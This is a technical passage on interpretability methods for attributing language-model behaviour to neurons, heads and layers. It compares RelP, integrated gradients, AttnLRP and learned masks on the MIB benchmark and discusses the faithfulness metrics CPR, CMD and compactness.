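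The rule for SiLU handles the point at about −1.28 where the function has zero slope. A gate with that value passes no gradient back to earlier layers, although it still helps determine the neuron's activation. RelP gives each of the two branches half the credit. Together, these rules make the backward pass behave as if the model were close to linear, so the total score stays the same from layer to layer without integration.

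But with attention weights held constant, a neuron that matters only because it changes which word a later attention layer attends to will score zero. The verb experiments compare RelP only with integrated gradients, not with plain gradient times activation, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the new rules.

Arora and colleagues also used RelP, with a zero baseline, on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons that scored at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of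 the 50 questions, scaling one neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions show that the chosen neurons matter, but not that the other 234 do. The researchers had to exclude 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons were always active, and a zero baseline selects neurons of this kind, while a mean baseline would mostly remove them.

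### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB covers more tasks and models, but its units are attention heads, whole feed-forward layers and the connections between them, not neurons. The tasks in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) are identifying which of two people receives an object, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, and the models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the benchmark's rule for measuring circuit size, "neurons" means coordinates of a component's output, not the hidden activations discussed here (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

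With counterfactual values outside the circuit, MIB measures faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is now the share of the model in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help produce the correct answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD), the measure on which counterfactual baselines beat means, is lower when the circuit behaves like the full model.

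The two can favour different rankings. Suppose three components contribute +3, −2 and +1 to a logit difference that totals 2 in the full model. One can add them in order of score or in order of absolute value.

| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2 and 3 components | Average | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +1, −2 | 1.5, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| +3, −2, +1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The first order has the better CPR because it leaves the harmful component until last, while the second has the better CMD. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that CMD can also penalise a method for correctly identifying a harmful component. If the method ranks by absolute score, the component enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

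For connections in Llama 3.1, RelP and the simplest gradient method, attribution patching with counterfactual values, both had an average CMD of 0.08. Integrated gradients averaged 0.10 when it varied the inputs and 0.16 when it varied the activations. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark despite this tie, and they report only the best of several RelP variants.

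### What integration adds for heads and layers

*Matryoshka Attribution* tuned and reran many of the methods on MIB. It also introduced a third measure, compactness, which uses the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original answer above the counterfactual one. The measure averages this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for more. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations of model and task in the validation data. The average CPR for patching comes from the paper's 12 individual results.

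| Heads and whole layers | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
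| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Patching one component at a time | none (63,000–144,000 forward) | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Increasing the number of integration steps from five to ten improved both measures by more than half, but increasing it further to 30 made no real difference. Expected gradients, which evaluates one random point on each prompt's path, did just as well as the ten-step version with a tenth of the passes.

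Patching measures each component's individual effect exactly, but it ranked components slightly less well than ten-step integrated gradients. This would be expected if components can replace each other, since a component with a replacement gets a low patching score. The paper also reports the reverse experiment, which restores one original component at a time in a run on the counterfactual prompt. That ranking had an average CPR of 0.28, barely above the roughly 0.25 for a random order. Restoring a single component has no effect if the answer needs several components together, as in $F=ab$.

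RelP's result is much worse here than in the verb experiments. One reason may be that it treats attention weights as constant. A variant that lets the ordinary gradient through them reached 0.85. AttnLRP, a related method from 2024, reached 1.32. It also passes credit through the attention weights but halves it where two quantities multiply.

The disagreement between the weaker gradient methods and the stronger ones, which include AttnLRP, was mainly about whole feed-forward layers. This has a direct consequence for neurons. A layer's output is $o=\sum_i h_iv_i$, so with counterfactual values $o'$ and $h'_i$,

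$$(o-o')\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}=\sum_i(h_i-h'_i)\,v_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}=\sum_i\mathrm{GA}_i.$$

For both gradient times activation and IG-inputs, a layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. If the two methods score a layer differently, the totals for its neurons must therefore differ too. The methods can also rank the neurons differently even when they give the layer the same score.

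### Neurons and learned masks

*Matryoshka Attribution* also ranked neurons in Llama, treating each token position separately. It used the four verb tasks and four arithmetic tasks, which involve adding numbers, months, weekdays or hours. Integrated gradients varied the inputs here, whereas it varied the activations in Arora and colleagues' verb experiments.

Three of the methods learn a mask. They train a score for each neuron and convert it to a weight between 0 and 1. Each neuron's value is then mixed with its counterfactual value, and the weight sets how much of the original value is kept. In Matryoshka attribution, the weight is $\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, with $c_k$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k=1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k=2$. Because $k$ changes at every training step, one set of scores has to work for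 all circuit sizes. The two older methods, differentiable binary masking and node pruning, train a mask for one level of sparsity at a time.

Each method could use up to 5,000 backward passes per task. The table shows CPR on the test data, averaged across the paper's results for individual tasks.

| Neurons in Llama | Verbs | Arithmetic | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1.77 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
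| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Expected gradients | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.92 | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| Node pruning | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 6.05 | 3.48 | 4.76 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.50 | 5.94 | 6.22 |

For neurons, integration made almost no difference to CPR. Gradient times activation did slightly worse than integrated gradients on three of the four verb tasks and slightly better on all four arithmetic tasks. Integration mattered much more for ranking heads and whole layers on the same arithmetic tasks, where gradient times activation had a CPR of 0.14, below that of a random order, while integrated gradients averaged about 1.1.

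One likely reason is that replacing a single neuron changes the model much less than replacing a whole layer, so the model's response is closer to linear. Misranking a few neurons among millions also does far less damage than ranking one essential layer near the bottom, because every circuit that leaves out that layer may fail.

### Why the learned ranking has such a high CPR

Matryoshka attribution's CPR of 6.22 means that many of its circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does, which they can do by leaving out neurons that favour the counterfactual answer. Such circuits are not faithful in the ordinary sense. CPR is the average faithfulness, and CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1. CMD can't be smaller than the distance of CPR from 1, so these rankings must have an average CMD of at least 5.2. A random order has a CPR of about 0.25 and a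 CMD of about 0.75. Matryoshka attribution therefore has the best CPR in the table, but its CMD would be worse than that of a random order.

The large gap between 1.47 and 6.22 also suggests that interactions between neurons matter, although the benchmark doesn't separate them from errors in the scores. If neurons' effects simply added up, patching them one at a time would give the best possible ranking for every circuit size, and training could not improve on it. Integrated gradients could then fall short of that ranking only through errors in its estimates.

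The advantage is much smaller on compactness. *Matryoshka Attribution* reports that its method either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the kind of component. Integrated gradients does relatively better on this measure for two reasons. Compactness only measures whether the original answer beats the counterfactual one, so exaggerating the preference doesn't improve a circuit's score. It also weights circuit sizes differently. Circuits with between 0.1% and 1% of the neurons account for less than 1% of the range that CPR averages over, but a third of the range on a logarithmic scale. CPR depends mostly on how a method orders the middle and bottom of its list, while compactness depends more on the top, which matters more to someone looking for a few neurons.

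Even compactness may not test how well a method ranks its top neurons. The smallest circuit on MIB's grid contains 0.1% of the units, or about 2,750 neurons for a six-token prompt. That is more than ten times the 200 neurons that were enough in the verb experiments of Arora and colleagues. Two methods could therefore choose quite different sets of 200 and score equally well on this grid.

The comparison also favours Matryoshka attribution because its training objective is close to the test. The method is trained to increase the logit difference over uniformly drawn circuit sizes, which is the quantity CPR averages, apart from the partial replacements and a normalising factor. The test prompts are new, so the method hasn't memorised them, but the gradient methods were not optimised for this measure. The ranking of neurons also depends on which circuit sizes the training emphasises. When the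 researchers drew small sizes more often, the average CPR for neurons fell from 6.22 to 3.90, though across the benchmark this change allowed the method to beat integrated gradients on compactness.

The result also depends on the optimiser. With the default settings of Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update, compactness for neurons was worse than with integrated gradients. Increasing a constant that controls how much information about gradient size is kept after rescaling fixed this. The tuning is shown on addition, one of the eight test tasks. With plain gradient descent and more frequent small sizes, the average CPR was only 1.65, close to that of integrated gradients. On addition, low learning rates produced neuron rankings similar to those of integrated gradients, while higher rates produced different rankings with better benchmark scores.

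All the neuron results come from templated prompts. In the verb tasks, the subject and the last noun are always in the same places, so one can average a neuron's score at position 5 over hundreds of sentences. In ordinary text, position 5 could contain anything. Arora and colleagues' experiment without counterfactual prompts uses the same templates, so it doesn't test whether the results hold for ordinary text. MIB's results on connections suggest that less regular material is harder. On the tasks about people and arithmetic, RelP, attribution patching and both forms of integrated gradients all had a CMD of 0.01 or less with counterfactual baselines. On the science questions, which come from an existing collection and have no common template, the same methods had CMDs between 0.11 and 0.37.
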